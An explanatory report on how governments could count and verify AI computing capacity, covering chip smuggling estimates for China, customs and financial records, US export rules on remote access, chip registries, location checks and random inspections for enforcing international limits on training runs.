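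The department could improve the second without giving up the first by asking developers to file the figures that DeepSeek published voluntarily: the type of chip, the chip-hours, the size of the model and the number of tokens. A regulator could then calculate the compute in two ways and investigate if the results differed. Where a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills would provide an independent record of the hours. Developers that own their chips, as DeepSeek does, would have to provide their own logs, and a state regulator has little power to demand logs from a company in China.

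## Tracing chips sold abroad and checking an international limit

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the best available test of whether a government can locate computing capacity. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, can demand their records. Even so, the most detailed public estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

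States that agreed to limit the training of AI models would need a far better count than that.

### What customs records show

Customs officers classify goods by an international list of codes, none of which is for AI chips alone. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two of these codes as stand-ins. The code for processors and controllers covered $304 billion of imports worldwide in 2023, and a code for computing machines, including servers, covered $35 billion.

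Neither category fits well. Nvidia's revenue from data center computing was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even if all of that had crossed a border as processors, it would have been only 13% of the first category. The second category is smaller than Nvidia's revenue alone, so many AI servers are probably declared under other codes.

Chips also cross borders inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes a tenth, so it should import about 15% of them. Customs data show 3%. Most of the missing chips presumably arrive inside phones, cars and servers.

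A sudden change in trade can still be informative. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of these machines may have gone on to China, but data centers in Malaysia also need servers, and they have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

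Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can help trace smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 study summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so Chinese importers have less reason than the exporters to hide them from customs.

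Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. If goods stop in Hong Kong, for example, the exporting country may record Hong Kong as the destination. The gap is also measured in dollars rather than chips. At the prices in the largest alleged smuggling case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

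Customs records are more useful for broad comparisons between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. An error of a few percentage points would not change which country has more.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of its evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

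Later estimates also cover 2025. One came from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that legal sales can be hard to count too, because Nvidia sold its older A100 chip worldwide and nobody knows exactly how many went to China. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also compares the other two.

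| Estimate | Period | Median, thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103 | 13–599 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159 | 64–419 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452 | 194–1,300 |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 663 | 294–1,593 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

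Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total.

In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest that most of the servers did. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has publicly established where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for none having reached China.

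A strict count would include only the servers that the indictment explicitly places in China, and none of Megaspeed's chips. It would come to about 60,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's final estimate.

The rest depends on how much smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found about 25% of it, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion (the rate for corporate fraud is 33%). This gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that Epoch AI counts roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents as having arrived. The evidence does not establish the true detection rate. The estimate would be 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling came to light, and about 165,000 if 80% did.

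The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. The low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which narrows the final range. That range is probably too narrow, because some of the same cases appear in both calculations, so the errors are not independent.

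Procurement records are much firmer evidence, but they cover very little. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, read Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips for 2025, 5,000 times as many. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

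Epoch AI estimates that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) has no better figures. It treats its data on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound and omits China from its chart of planned systems. These figures are good enough to show that the export controls leak badly, but too imprecise to show whether China has gained more computing power from smuggling or from legal supply.

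### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a November 2026 New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that engineers from a Chinese company had gone to Malaysia to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. In both cases, a perfect map of where the world's chips are would have placed the chips in Malaysia without showing that Chinese companies were using them.

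Such rentals were generally legal. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

That changed on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will supply significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data center starts supplying such customers later. Data centers that were already supplying them must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

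"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted together across data centers that work as one system. At a realistic speed, 760 H100s could match DeepSeek-V3's training computation in about four months, but they would need ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law applies.

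To comply, exporters and data centers must track information that nobody previously had to collect for this purpose. They must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centers must also track how much computing each group of customers uses and when that changes. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter reports the transaction.

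A record of who rents the chips doesn't show what the renters use them for. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or posts for users, so someone will have to distinguish this work from the training of general models. Outside analysts could only guess at this split for Meta. A data center operator may know more, but a customer's workload is usually confidential.

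The new records also depend on cooperation abroad. The US government had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune reported in March 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there should comply with the new rule, according to AsiaOne.

### Registries and location checks

A registry would record the owner and location of each advanced chip from the day it left the factory. Shavit (2023) proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on verifying limits on AI training. A registry could have shown at once whether Megaspeed still had its 136,000 chips, provided someone checked the entries against the machines.

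A location check would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because networks add their own delays. The method also works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key.

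The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. But BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule includes neither a registry nor a location check.

Nvidia has objected to building government controls into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. This argument is stronger against remote shutdown than against locating chips. Reuters reported that by December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could show a chip's location, so the disagreement may be over who sees the location and whether customers can refuse.

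China objects that location checks could be used for espionage. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China is unlikely to trust a location check that only an American company or agency controls. An international body might be more acceptable, but it would need access to security designs that chipmakers guard closely.

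The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) called the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, "uninformed by accurate data". SIA (2025) also objected that the government had not formally consulted companies. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. The complaint about data may well have been fair, but the association's members hold many of the sales records that would have improved the data.

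### What an agreed limit on training would need

US export law already includes one limit that depends on counting chips. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China must show that the total performance of their exports won't exceed 50% of what goes to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of remote users in China and seven other places. The 50% limit is fairly easy to check because the same companies sell to both markets and keep records of both.

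A limit on training runs would be harder to verify because the total number of chips doesn't show how anyone uses them. Researchers have proposed several layers of checks to deal with this.

Shavit's version has three layers. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model to its memory. The developer would give inspectors a record of how it trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. The registry would show whether anyone was keeping chips outside the system. The first two layers test whether the developer is telling the truth about the chips it has declared, and only the third covers chips it hasn't declared.

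*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But much of the hardware doesn't exist yet or has had little testing, and a government determined to cheat would presumably try to defeat several layers at once.

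Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could begin without the new hardware if they accepted more intrusive inspections, because physical access to data centers can often replace technology that isn't ready. This is probably the most practical starting point, though governments that regard their data centers as military assets would find such access hard to accept.

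The size of the limit affects how hard it is to check. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could safely ignore smaller ones. But they would have to find every larger cluster, including those only slightly above the threshold.

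### Why a 1% error is too large

Suppose states agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. A run of that size therefore takes:

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million) = about 32,000 H100s*

A developer willing to wait a year would need only 8,000.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A 1% error in that count would be 200,000, enough for six such runs at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Starting from the roughly 3.7 million H100-equivalents sold in the third quarter of 2025, that rate implies cumulative sales of about 42 million by the end of September 2026.

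| Amount of computing | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the total at the end of 2025 | 200,000 | 6 |
| 1% of the total in September 2026 | 420,000 | 13 |
| Correction to Epoch AI's ownership data, April 2026 | 1,000,000 | 31 |
| Gap between low and high estimates of smuggling | 1,300,000 | 41 |

Epoch AI was correcting an ordinary mistake. It had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, so it counted them twice and overstated the world total by about 5%. An error of that size is harmless for most purposes, and Epoch AI found and published it. But if inspectors checking an international limit made the same mistake, they could accuse a country of hiding a million H100s that didn't exist.

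To rule out a single secret run, inspectors would need a count accurate to within 0.08%. They would also have to keep it up to date, because at the estimated rate for the third quarter of 2026, chipmakers were selling enough computing power for another such run about every eight hours.

No published method comes close to this accuracy, and better estimates of revenue and prices won't get there. Inspectors would need serial numbers.

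### What random inspections can do

Random checks can find violations without inspecting every chip. If 1% of chips are involved in a banned run, a randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being involved. The chance that 300 such chips are all uninvolved is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved, not on the total number of chips.

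However, one banned run would use far less than 1% of the world's chips. The table is based on an assumed total of 42 million identical chips.

| Chips in the banned run | Share of all chips | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 | 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 32,000 (10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days) | 0.08% | 20% | 3,900 |
| 320 (10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days) | 0.0008% | 0.2% | 390,000 |

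Checking compliance with the 10²⁶ limit would take 3,900 checks every 90 days, which seems feasible, especially if inspectors could read the logs of many chips on one visit. A limit of 10²⁴ would require a hundred times as many checks, so it would have to rely on automatic monitoring of every chip.

These figures assume that a check always detects a violation. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need twice as many checks. The rate of false alarms must also be very low. If one check in a thousand wrongly indicated a violation, 3,900 checks would lead to about four false accusations against developers every 90 days. Inspectors could resolve most of these by checking again, but only if the agreement allowed it.

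Inspectors would have to choose chips at random rather than buildings. If one of 1,000 data centers that had declared their chips were breaking the rules, visits to 300 randomly chosen sites would have only a 30% chance of including it. Choosing chips from a single list makes inspectors more likely to visit large sites, where a big training run is easiest.

The method needs fewer checks in a country with fewer chips. If China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, a run using 32,000 would involve 1.7% of them, and about 180 checks would be enough. The United States, with perhaps 30 million, would need about 2,800. But the method can detect only runs that use chips on the list. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about a third of China's computing at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips, whose owners might not declare them.

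A registry of new chips would gradually cover most of the total. If sales kept growing at the same rate, the 42 million H100-equivalents sold before October 2026 would be only about 15% of all those sold by late 2028. But those older chips would still be enough for 1,300 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the registry would have to include them too, or the states would have to wait for them to wear out.

### Where financial records help

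Financial records can't show exactly how many chips were sold. For a single quarter of 2025, uncertainty about the B300's average price alone made the estimate uncertain by about 137,000 chips, enough for ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The figures are more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes financial intelligence and customs data among the methods that need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. The Megaspeed case shows how this can work. Trade records gave the number of chips the company had imported, and a physical inventory gave the number at its sites. Neither figure would have raised suspicion without the other to compare it with.

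A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 13,000 B300s, which would cost about $550 million at $43,000 each, not counting the building and power supply. Renting H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million. An unknown company that borrowed or spent that much would be fairly conspicuous to a bank, an auditor or a tax authority.

The same purchase would be almost invisible in the accounts of a large company. It would be about 1% of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's auditors would have no reason to object, because buying the chips would be legal and only their use would break the agreement.

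Financial records would be least useful against a government that made its own chips and paid for them from a secret budget. Outside estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differed by a factor of four, even though there was no agreement to evade. If China let them in, inspectors could narrow that gap by visiting the few factories that can make advanced chips and comparing their output with the registry.
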